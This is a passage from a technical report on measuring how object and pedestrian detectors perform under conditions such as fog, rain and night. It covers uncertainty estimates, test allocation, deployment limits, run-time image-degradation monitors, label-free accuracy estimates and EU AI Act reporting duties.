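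This fractional update is simple, but it doesn't use the detector's result to revise the probability of rain. If the detector fails more often in rain, a miss makes rain more likely, so a full Bayesian calculation would assign more than 0.8 of the failure to rain. Fractional counts also can't separate two situations if their probabilities are the same for every image. After a thousand images with the same 80/20 split, rain and dry weather would have almost the same estimated recall, even if their true recalls were very different.

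Finally, the method combines the situations into a weighted total:

$$E = \sum_i \pi_i E_i$$

where *πᵢ* is how often situation *i* occurs. This is the identity from the weather table in the first section, with estimates in place of known accuracies. Subjective Logic has its own operator for this step, which also carries over the uncertainty about each estimate and about the frequencies.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated results from eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. This test mainly checks the calculation, because the simulation satisfied every assumption of the method. In both the simulation and the pedestrian experiment, each result belonged to one known situation, so neither tested the fractional update.

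### Results for pedestrians

The pedestrian experiment used YOLOv12, a recent object detector, trained on the dashcam images of BDD100K and tested on that dataset's 10,000 validation images. Each person in an image counts as one trial. The Wilson intervals in the last column are not from the paper.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Stated uncertainty | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
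| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.647–0.659 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.636–0.664 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.10–0.43 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people, or 22.7%. Adding the two imaginary trials gives (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 6/24 = 0.25. In Subjective Logic, belief is 5/24 = 0.208 and uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083, and belief plus half the uncertainty is also 0.25.

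The estimate is therefore slightly higher than the recall the detector achieved. With a base rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.217, and with 0.9 it would be 0.283. The base rate affects the estimate more when there is less data. For example, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, but its estimated recall in that condition is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.33. For a safety decision, a cautious team would choose a lower base rate.

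The stated uncertainty of 0.083 depends only on the number of trials and does not mean "plus or minus eight points". The interval runs from 0.10 to 0.43, and even that may be too narrow, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same image.

Recall in the foggy situation is 0.25, and even the top of the interval is far below the recall in clear daytime images. Herd and colleagues classify this situation as one where recall seems adequate but the evidence is thin. The evidence is thin, but the recall doesn't seem adequate. More images would show how bad the performance is, but are unlikely to show that it is good.

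### Equal averages and 21 times the uncertainty

The weighted total for pedestrians is 0.6532, the same as the pooled recall, because the weights come from the same test images as the recall figures. The agreement is therefore not evidence of the recall to expect in a car that meets a different mix of conditions. With an invented profile of 60% clear daytime, 30% rainy night and 10% fog at dawn or dusk, the weighted recall would be 0.59.

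The stated uncertainty of the weighted total, however, is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled figure's 0.000081. The intervals differ by less, with the weighted total's running from roughly 0.626 to 0.681 and the pooled figure's from 0.647 to 0.659. The paper concludes that the pooled figure may be overconfident, because it hides the poorly tested situations and the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

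The pooled interval is correct for the average over the same mix of weather as the test images, provided that the trials are independent. It already allows for chance variation in how many foggy images the sample contains. The warning is fair for anyone who applies the pooled figure to fog or to a different mix of weather.

Much of the factor of 21 also follows from the method's definitions. The method gives each situation its own two imaginary trials, so a simple average of the stated uncertainty over *k* well-tested situations, weighted by their data, is about *k* times the pooled uncertainty, even if the detector does equally well in all of them. CUBICS uses a more complicated operator, and the factor ranged from 15 to 25 across four classes of object. Still, a large factor doesn't establish that the situations differ or that the pooled interval was 21 times too narrow. The recall of 0.25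 in one row and 0.65 in another is better evidence for separate figures.

### Limits of the method

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. The method counts every miss equally, although missing a fully visible person nearby is worse than missing someone far away behind a van. Failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. The method never gives old results less weight, so its estimates can lag when the detector's performance changes. The weighted total covers only situations that somebody thought to list.

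Wrong labels are a particular problem where data are scarce. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear daytime results into the foggy situation and found that even small amounts visibly raised its estimate. The formula shows how sensitive it is. If 22 of the 4,242 clear daytime results carried the wrong label, with 14 people found and 8 missed, the estimate for fog would rise from 0.25 to (5 + 14 + 1) / (44 + 2) = 0.43. The stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.043, so the estimate would look better supported as it became less accurate. (The paper reports that uncertainty increases with mislabelling, which is hard to square with its formula.)

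With dozens of factors, most situations would have few results or none, so the estimates would mostly reflect the base rate. The paper mentions hierarchical models and targeted testing as remedies but doesn't try either. A third remedy is the pair coverage described in the last section.

### Covering pairs of factors

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives an example with 20 factors, each with three possible values. These factors have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs of values (190 pairs of factors, with nine pairs of values for each).

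With five factors of four levels, there are 160 pairs of values, and each condition covers ten of them. A well-chosen set of 16 conditions covers all 160. At 2,995 trials per condition, this set takes about 48,000 trials, compared with three million for every combination. The reduction grows with the number of factors. According to the reference entry *Combinatorial Testing*, 20 factors with five levels have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests can cover all the pairs.

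The results apply directly only to the 16 conditions. For the other 1,008, the team has to assume that no important failure occurs only when three or more factors coincide. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve at most six. It therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, not just pairs.

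That evidence comes from ordinary software, where a bug usually appears whenever its conditions are met. But a detector in fog finds some pedestrians and misses others, so we can learn very little from one image per pair of conditions. Cheng and colleagues have experts assign a weight to each condition, then multiply the two weights in a pair to get the number of images it needs. If rain and night both have a weight of 3, the test set needs nine images of rainy nights. However, the weights express importance, and nine images are far too few for a useful confidence interval.

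Coverage also accounts only for the factors and values that were listed. Sahu and Carlan calculated pair coverage for a set of railway images and got 99.71%, or 712 of 714 pairs. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the calculation didn't count fog as missing. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score for marking tracks and other objects fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

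### Sharing strength between conditions

A hierarchical model estimates all conditions together and lets those with little data borrow from the others. In its simplest form, it replaces the two imaginary trials with a larger number whose success rate reflects the other conditions. Suppose the model learned from the data that recall varies around 0.55 and that this knowledge is worth 20 trials (both numbers are invented). It then adds 11 successes and 9 failures to each condition:

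| Situation | Observed | CUBICS | With shared strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The estimates for conditions with plenty of data barely change, but the estimate for fog rises a lot. If fog is like the other conditions, 0.38 is the better estimate, because 22 people could easily be an unlucky sample. If fog is exceptionally hard, the model makes a dangerous condition look safer than it is. A good hierarchical model estimates from the data how much conditions differ, and relies less on the other conditions when they differ greatly, but it can't detect that one untested condition is an exception.

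A more useful version borrows only from related conditions. It describes recall through its log-odds, the logarithm of pedestrians found per pedestrian missed:

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = \mu + a_{\text{weather}} + b_{\text{light}} + c_{\text{weather, light}}$$

The model estimates the effect of fog (*a*) from all foggy images and the effect of dusk (*b*) from all images at dusk. The last term, *c*, is the difference between the effect of a combination and the sum of its separate effects. The model keeps *c* close to zero unless the data support a larger effect. With five factors of four levels each, a model with only separate effects needs 16 numbers, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

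A team can check such a model by leaving out a condition that has plenty of data, predicting recall in that condition from the other conditions, and comparing the prediction with the measured value. If the predictions are often wrong, the team shouldn't rely on the model for conditions it can't test.

### Deciding where to test next

The cheapest remedy is often to stop collecting images of fine weather. Consider the four conditions from the weather table in the first section, with accuracies of 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and a budget of 10,000 independent images. The team can divide them in at least three ways:

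| | In proportion to use | Best for overall accuracy | Same precision everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear images | 6,000 | 4,140 | 553 |
| Rain images | 2,000 | 2,427 | 1,709 |
| Night images | 1,500 | 2,427 | 3,038 |
| Fog images | 500 | 1,006 | 4,700 |
| Interval for fog | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| Interval for overall accuracy | ±0.5 points | ±0.5 points | ±0.9 points |

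The middle column makes the number of images proportional to *πᵢ*√(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)), where *pᵢ* is the accuracy in condition *i*. The last column makes it proportional to *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which gives every condition equal precision. The figure for fog is then three times as precise as it is when sampling in proportion to use, and the overall figure loses less than half a point of precision. This is usually a good trade for a performance profile.

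Both formulas depend on the accuracies that the test is meant to measure, so the team starts with a small pilot test in every condition and uses the results to decide how to distribute the remaining test images. It can then concentrate on the conditions where it is still unclear whether the detector performs well enough, as in the boundary search in the last section. Where performance is clearly too low, as in the foggy images above, improving the detector is more useful than measuring it more precisely.

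A plain average over the test sample is misleading once the sample no longer matches the mix of conditions in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs into small regions and weights the results by the operational profile. Testers can also weight individual images this way. If fog makes up 5% of use but half of the test, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and every other image gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

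This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which testers draw more cases from where failures are likely, then weight the results to correct for it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that very large weights are a sign of poorly chosen cases, because a few results then dominate the estimate.

Adaptive testing also needs a stopping rule. If a team keeps adding foggy images and stops the first time the interval meets the requirement, each check is another chance to pass by luck, so the true confidence is below 95%. The team should fix the number of images for the final test in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

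## How should a performance profile guide deployment and monitoring?

A performance profile shows how well a detector works in each condition, but somebody still has to decide in which conditions the car may rely on it. In the weather table from the first section, the detector's accuracy was 0.97 in clear weather, 0.90 in rain, 0.80 at night and 0.55 in fog, and these conditions made up 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of use. (A real decision would look at recall and false alarms separately.)

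| Where the car uses the detector | Share of use | Accuracy there | Errors per 10,000 field images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four conditions | 100% | 0.910 | 905 |
| Everywhere except fog | 95% | 0.928 | 680 |
| Clear weather and rain | 80% | 0.953 | 380 |

The car may use the detector everywhere if the requirement is an average of at least 0.90, but only in clear weather and rain if the requirement is at least 0.85 in every condition.

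### Averages and minimums

An average is the right basis when individual errors do little harm and can offset one another. A city that counts pedestrians to decide where to build crossings needs a good yearly total, which poor counts on a few foggy days hardly affect. For automatic braking, a minimum for each condition makes more sense, because good performance in sunshine doesn't protect a person crossing in fog.

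The minimum acceptable performance depends on what happens without the detector. If a driver is steering and the detector only adds emergency braking, finding half the pedestrians in fog may be better than finding none, provided the detector causes few false alarms and the driver doesn't rely on it. If the car is driving itself, the same performance is unacceptable.

A team can also keep the average but weight each error by the harm it does:

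$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i \pi_i\,(1-p_i)\,c_i$$

Here *πᵢ* is the share of use, *pᵢ* the accuracy and *cᵢ* the harm per error in condition *i*. In the example, 58% of the errors occur at night or in fog. If each of these does five times as much harm as an error in clear weather or rain, together they cause 87% of the harm. Agreeing on the values of *cᵢ* is difficult.

A minimum accuracy should be compared with the whole confidence interval, not just the measured accuracy. For the 500 rain images in the original test, the Wilson interval runs from 0.871 to 0.923, so the component passes in rain because the whole interval is above the minimum of 0.85. For the 400 night images, the interval runs from 0.758 to 0.836, so the component fails at night. With only 100 rain images, the interval would have run from 0.826 to 0.945, which includes the minimum, and the team would have had to test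 more before deciding.

Whether the detector meets its minimums also depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. Suppose its accuracy is 0.93 in drizzle and 0.78 in downpours, and four fifths of the rain images show drizzle. Its accuracy for "rain" is then 0.90, which passes even though the detector fails in downpours. The team should therefore use the hazard analysis to set the conditions before it sees the results.

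### When the operational profile is wrong

The shares of use are often guesses, so the result is worth recalculating with different ones. For example, a dark winter month might have 30% clear weather, 25% rain, 35% night and 10% fog.

| Where the car uses the detector | Expected mix: share of use | Expected mix: accuracy | Winter month: share of use | Winter month: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
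| All four conditions | 100% | 0.910 | 100% | 0.851 |
| Everywhere except fog | 95% | 0.928 | 90% | 0.884 |
| Clear weather and rain | 80% | 0.953 | 55% | 0.938 |

The overall average drops by 0.42 percentage points for each percentage point of use that shifts from clear weather to fog. It therefore falls below 0.90 if fog makes up a little over 7% of use instead of 5%. That margin is too small to base a deployment decision on a guess about the weather.

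The minimum rule is less sensitive to a wrong profile because it allows the same two conditions in any month, and no mix of the two can bring the average below 0.90. A wrong profile does affect how often the car can use the detector, which would be unavailable for almost half of the winter month.

### The Reliability Assessment Model

Accuracy can vary a lot within a condition as broad as rain. Dong and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. Their Reliability Assessment Model estimates *λ*, the chance that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

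$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λᵢ* is the error rate there. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. Images with different correct answers usually differ by at least some minimum amount, so in cells smaller than this, all inputs should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. The method puts a small, smooth hump on every recorded input and adds up the humps, so cells near many recorded inputs get a high weight.
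3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by drawing random inputs from it and counting the model's mistakes. The correct answer comes from labelled data in the cell. If there are none, the model's own majority answer counts as correct, and if the labels conflict, the error rate is set to 100%.
4. Add up the weighted error rates, and combine their uncertainties into an upper confidence limit.

The first test of this method used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average error rate over the cells was 0.30%. The weighted average was higher, at 0.49%, because the errors clustered near the middle of the square, where inputs were common.

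On the ordinary test set, however, the same model got 1.8% wrong. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, this figure estimates the same probability *λ*, yet the model's upper confidence limit is far lower, at 0.49%. Dong and colleagues interpret the lower error rate in the cells as a sign of robustness, but the rule for empty cells may explain part of the gap. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and the cell counts as free of errors.

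The method needs seven assumptions, two of which share the second row here:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The recorded data represent actual use | Developers often collect equal amounts of data for each class |
| Each cell has one correct answer, and the data show how small the cells must be | Sparse data or wrong labels give the wrong cell size |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | There may be regions where it mostly fails |
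| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | A change in lighting alters many pixels together |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | They depend on the same classifier and data |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of cells to test | The weights may be just as uncertain |

Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so the method compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimates the weights from those, and tests a random sample of cells. On CIFAR-10, a cell covers changes of up to 0.1 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even thin haze can change a dark pixel by more than that, so an image of a foggy street is not in the same cell as an image of that street in clear weather. The method therefore doesn't measure performance in fog unless the recorded data include it.

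Random pixel changes within the cells also affect which classifier looks better. Training against adversarial inputs raised the CIFAR-10 test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated *λ*. This training is an improvement only if the inputs in use vary like the random changes. Named conditions are easier to check for a pedestrian detector, because testers can photograph a rainy night.

### From component errors to system risk

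Some detector errors cause accidents, but the rest of the vehicle corrects others. Dong and colleagues trace how failures combine using diagrams called fault trees. In their example, an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables can misclassify an object and move too close to something it should avoid. The probabilities of two independent failures multiply if an accident requires both at once, and roughly add if either is enough and both probabilities are small. Engineers can calculate the risk of an accident from the component's error rate, or work backwards from a tolerable risk to the error rate they can allow.

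Average error rates are especially misleading when multiplied together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe two cameras whose detectors each find 85% of vehicles. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the real figure depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and advise using the worst case if possible.

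A performance profile shows why. The four accuracies in the weather example can be treated as recalls, and the shares of use as shares of pedestrians. If two identical cameras miss people independently within each condition, squaring the average miss rate of 9% suggests that both cameras miss 0.8% of pedestrians, but squaring each condition's miss rate before averaging gives 1.9%. More than half of these double misses happen in fog, where each camera misses 20% of people. Even the 1.9% figure is optimistic, since a person whom one camera can't see in fog is probably hard for the other to see as well. A second sensor is most useful if its weak conditions are different from the first's.

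Using repeated frames can also help a lot. In evidence that Bloomfield and colleagues collected, a detector found 87% of traffic lights in single images, but a system that used successive frames found every red light in its test within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of at least 80 metres. With satellite positioning and a map of the lights, the system identified every light. From this, they suggest claiming only that the system finds 95% of the lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence. By the zero-failure formula in the last section, about 18 lights without a miss would support that claim.

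Pedestrians are harder because they move and no map shows where to expect them. One tracker that Bloomfield and colleagues cite lost 19% of pedestrians over 20 consecutive frames. Checking more frames helps little if the detector misses the same person every time.

The timing of an error matters too. At 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres per second, so a detection one second late leaves 14 metres less for braking, even though the test may count it as a success. Requiring a detection in several frames before the car brakes prevents some false alarms, but the car travels further before braking. A team that knows the recall at each distance, in each condition, can calculate whether the car can still stop in time despite the delay.

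### Choosing and switching models

If one model is better in daylight and another in the dark, a car could carry both and switch between them. Paterson and colleagues suggested this for haze after comparing DeepCert's curves. For a rough estimate of the benefit using the low-light results from *AegisBench*, suppose 80% of people appear in normal light and 20% in images 1.6 stops darker.

| | Recall in normal light | Recall 1.6 stops darker | Overall recall |
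| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv11 only | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.750 |
| Faster R-CNN only | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.787 |
| Perfect switching | 0.891 | 0.419 | 0.797 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing Faster R-CNN. Switching between models adds one more point, but that advantage disappears if the system picks the wrong model more than about 17% of the time. The team would also have to test and maintain two models. Switching would be worth more if the second model were much worse in normal light.

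Switching models also can't make a condition safe if no available model is good enough. Even the better detector misses more than half of the people in the darker images, so the search team should fly lower, add lights or not rely on the detector. Becker and colleagues mention switching as a possible response to poor images but don't test it.

### Monitors trained on degraded images

A car can restrict or switch a detector only if it can identify the current condition. A clock and a rain sensor help identify some conditions. A map can also help. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the maximum speed if the detector doesn't report a traffic light where the map shows one. For dirt on the lens or thick haze, the car may need a run-time monitor that examines the images.

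Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained such a monitor for one of the traffic sign classifiers from the DeepCert study. They took 4,110 images of speed limit signs and applied five levels of haze and five of blur in every combination, which gave 25 versions of the test set. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and assigned it to one of three modes:

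| Classifier's accuracy | Response of the vehicle | Versions of the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% or more | Normal operation | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Lower top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

The monitor is a second neural network that predicts an image's mode. It was right for 92% of the test images. Always predicting "normal operation" would have been right for 60%, so the monitor did learn to recognise degraded images. The thresholds are only illustrative, and a car that misreads 30% of speed limits shouldn't be in normal operation.

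The test was also easy. The researchers split the degraded images at random, so versions of the same sign must have ended up in both the training and test sets. Both sets also contained the same kinds of artificial haze and blur, so the 92% doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise real fog or a lens covered in salt.

At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 8% means more than two wrong predictions every second. The paper suggests waiting for several high-risk images before warning, and notes that too many false warnings may lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off.

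### Recognising degraded images in general

Becker and colleagues built a monitor that works without advance knowledge of how much each kind of damage harms the detector. A small added network turns the image features that the detector has already calculated into a point in a new space. Training pulls together the points for different photographs with the same damage and pushes apart the points for photographs with different damage. Becker and colleagues call the result a degradation manifold, in which a point's position depends on the damage and much less on what the photograph shows.

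The monitor stores the average position of clean images, *μ*, and scores a new image at position *z* by its distance from it:

$$S = 1 - z\cdot\mu$$

Both *z* and *μ* are vectors, and *z* has length one. The team uses clean images to set the warning threshold so that only a chosen share of them cause a false warning.

The results are AUCs, here the chance that a degraded image gets a higher score than a clean one.

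| Monitor | Mildest damage | Strongest damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degradation manifold, on a YOLOv10 detector | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Activation histograms, the best alternative at the strongest level | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Detector's own confidence, best version | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The monitor also worked well on driving scenes from another dataset without retraining, with AUCs from 0.94 to 0.99. On real bad weather, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, depending on the dataset, the kind of weather and whether training had included artificial weather, which consistently helped. Because this range is so wide, a car maker has reason to test the monitor on its own cameras in the weather its cars will encounter.

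A monitor with a good AUC can still give many false warnings when bad conditions are rare. Suppose 5% of the images in use are foggy, and the monitor gives a warning for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about a third of its warnings are correct. Choosing the threshold requires weighing the harm from stopping unnecessarily against the harm from driving on in fog, and the AUC doesn't depend on either.

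Becker and colleagues state clearly that the score does not predict failure. A detector may work well on an image that looks damaged and miss a pedestrian in a perfect one. A team could tie the score more closely to failures by treating it as another severity scale and measuring recall at each level. The monitor's warning would then correspond to a known drop in recall, as Vardal and colleagues achieve with their modes.

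### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper attaches an estimate of the chance of error to each output of a model. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), it has these parts:

- A quality model measures what might degrade the input, for example with a rain sensor or a network trained to recognise rain.
- A quality impact model uses a decision tree to divide inputs into groups with similar uncertainty.
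- A scope compliance model estimates whether the component is being used outside its intended conditions.

According to *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018), one reason to make these estimates outside the model is that information that helps to judge uncertainty isn't always needed for the model's answer. For example, a rain sensor can help to judge how far to trust a pedestrian detector, even though it doesn't help to find pedestrians.

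The groups in the decision tree work like the rows of a performance profile. If the tree happened to find the four conditions in the weather example, a wrapper that used the upper ends of the Wilson intervals would attach these limits:

| Group | Test images | Errors | Measured error rate | Limit attached to each output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 9,000 | 270 | 3% | 3.4% |
| Rain | 500 | 50 | 10% | 13% |
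| Night | 400 | 80 | 20% | 24% |
| Fog | 100 | 45 | 45% | 55% |

The wrapper must also account for use outside the intended scope. If the current input has a chance *s* of being out of scope and the limit for its group is *u*, a cautious combined limit is *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*, which counts every out-of-scope output as wrong. With *s* = 0.10 in rain, the limit rises from 13% to 22%.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes wrappers as one of the approaches that can give statistical guarantees, and applies them to numeric medical data. Such a guarantee covers the average error rate in a group, not individual images, and it holds only if the test images represent that group in use. A wrapper that measures rain but not dirt on the lens will give the clear-weather limit to an image taken through a muddy lens. The tree can also change the limit sharply when an image has hardly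 changed. For example, if slightly heavier drizzle moves an image from "clear" to "rain", its limit rises from 3.4% to 13%.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) later added information from successive frames. Its wrapper for traffic sign recognition stores the model's recent outputs and treats disagreement among them as a possible indication of uncertainty. If the outputs for one speed limit sign are 50, then 80, then 50 again, caution is warranted even if each image looks clean. But a model that makes the same mistake in every frame would still seem reliable.

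### Estimating accuracy without labels

A fleet of cars can record millions of images, but calculating accuracy requires someone to label them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. The method measures agreement between pairs of neural networks, which is the share of images on which both give the same answer, right or wrong.

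Where accuracy on familiar and on shifted data forms a straight line across models, agreement usually forms almost the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so a team can use it to find the line and then read off the accuracy:

1. Run several models on the labelled test images and on the unlabelled field images.
2. For each pair of models, calculate the agreement on both sets.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b*.
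4. Estimate each model's field accuracy from its test accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{field}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}) + b$$

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on clean pictures should therefore reach 80.9% in this fog. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 80.0%, so the estimate is only about a point too high.

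The main version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others. The table compares its average error with that of ATC, which relies on the model's confidence scores.

| Shift | R² of agreement line | Error of agreement method, in points | Error of ATC, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
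| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The team can check from unlabelled data whether the agreements form a line. For the wildlife and tissue images they didn't, which was a correct sign that the estimates might be poor. But this check can miss problems. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreements formed a nearly perfect line, but its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for accuracy, and the estimates were almost four points off.

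The method needs at least three models, but these can be snapshots saved during a single training run. With snapshots, the average error was 2.2 points on another copy of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, and the main experiments used image classifiers. A pedestrian detector would first need a definition of agreement that includes people neither model detects.

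### When label-free estimates are too high

Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. If fog hides a pedestrian from both, or both rely on the same shortcut, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared three earlier methods for estimating accuracy without labels on many kinds of shift. The methods were accurate on average, but they usually overestimated accuracy. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell, so the methods are least trustworthy when conditions are worst. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, describe the same problem.

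Rosenfeld and Garg propose a pessimistic limit instead. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model on test images and disagree with it as much as possible on field images. If even a critic trained this way can't find much to disagree about, the original model is probably still accurate. With *d* for the share of images on which the two disagree, the limit is

$$\text{error}_{\text{field}} \le \text{error}_{\text{test}} + (d_{\text{field}} - d_{\text{test}}) + \text{sampling allowance}$$

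Suppose a model has a test error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of test images and 22% of field images. With 10,000 images of each kind, the sampling allowance at 95% confidence is 2.7 points. The field error should then be at most 5 + (22 − 2) + 2.7 = 27.7%.

This limit held in nearly all their experiments, including some where accuracy fell by 70%. It assumes that the correct answers differ from the model's no more than the critic's do, which nobody can fully check without labels. The limit can also be too pessimistic, because the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on field images that look like test images. Mishra and Liu weakened the requirement to disagree on such images, which gave tighter limits that remained reliable on their datasets.

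These estimates are better used as warnings. If the estimated accuracy drops in some district or month, the team knows which images to label first. It would be a mistake to approve a detector for use in fog based on any of these estimates.

### Updating the profile from field data

Field data can correct both the shares of use and the performance figures. The shares are easier to correct, because the team only has to know how often it rained, not whether the detector was right. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from incoming data and adding a method to detect sudden changes. Applying a new profile takes minutes, because the team only has to recalculate the weighted average.

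Updating the performance estimates requires labels, so the team should label a random sample from each condition in the field. The team can then use CUBICS to add the new successes and failures to the old counts, but the combined estimate can mislead if the condition has changed. Suppose that the detector was right on 450 of 500 rain images in the original test and on 170 of 200 in the field. The combined accuracy is 88.6%, with an interval from 0.860 to 0.907, so the detector still passes the limit of 0.85 in rain. The field images alone give 85%, with an interval from 0.794 to 0.893, which is too wide to show whether it passes. If the field rain is heavier than the test rain, the old images are evidence about a different condition. The team should label more field images and perhaps divide rain into two conditions.

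The images a car selects for upload are a biased sample. If it uploads only images with a detection, nobody will see the pedestrians the detector missed. If it turns the detector off in fog, there will be no new results to justify ever allowing the detector to operate there. Shadow mode solves the second problem because the detector keeps running.

A new version of the model needs a new profile, and its monitor may need retraining too. Vardal and colleagues derived their monitor's modes from one classifier's accuracy, and Becker and colleagues expect that a new detector design may require retraining their monitoring network. They also say a change of camera may require a new warning threshold.

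Bloomfield and colleagues recommend regression tests for a changed model and suggest releasing it to a few vehicles first. They also say the team should weigh the risk of updating against the risk of leaving the old version in service. With a profile for each version, the team can compare these risks in each condition, and may find that the new version performs better on average but misses more pedestrians at night.

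## What do standards and regulators ask developers to report?

A developer who has a performance profile for each version of a detector must decide how much of it to share with customers and authorities. The main standards and regulations require more than a single performance figure. None clearly requires a result for every operating condition, although several require most of the information that a table of those results would contain.

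They also differ in how binding they are. A law binds the companies it covers, a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, and guidance is advice. The European Union's AI Act is law, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the Act's current wording on what developers must tell their customers. The other three sources in the table are advisory: the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, the 2022 objectives of the Safety Critical Systems Club, and the study that Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator in March 2026.

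| Source | Status | Operative wording | What a developer would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, not yet applicable | "known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on that expected level" | A level of accuracy, and the circumstances that may change it |
| AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues | Guidance | "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness" | Evidence for both, across the expected kinds of variation |
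| COM2-3, Safety Critical Systems Club | Guidance | "Algorithm performance is measured objectively" | Measurements that relate to what the system needs |
| COM2-4, Safety Critical Systems Club | Guidance | "Performance boundaries are established and complied with" | The limits within which the measurements apply |
| Adelard | Advice to a regulator | "clearly specify the range of inputs" | Acceptable performance over a stated range of inputs |

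### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires the supplier of a "high-risk" system, called the provider, to give instructions for use to the system's user, called the deployer. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that "can be expected", the metrics used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or robustness. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for specific groups of people and give specifications for the input data.

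Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics. It sets no minimum figure.

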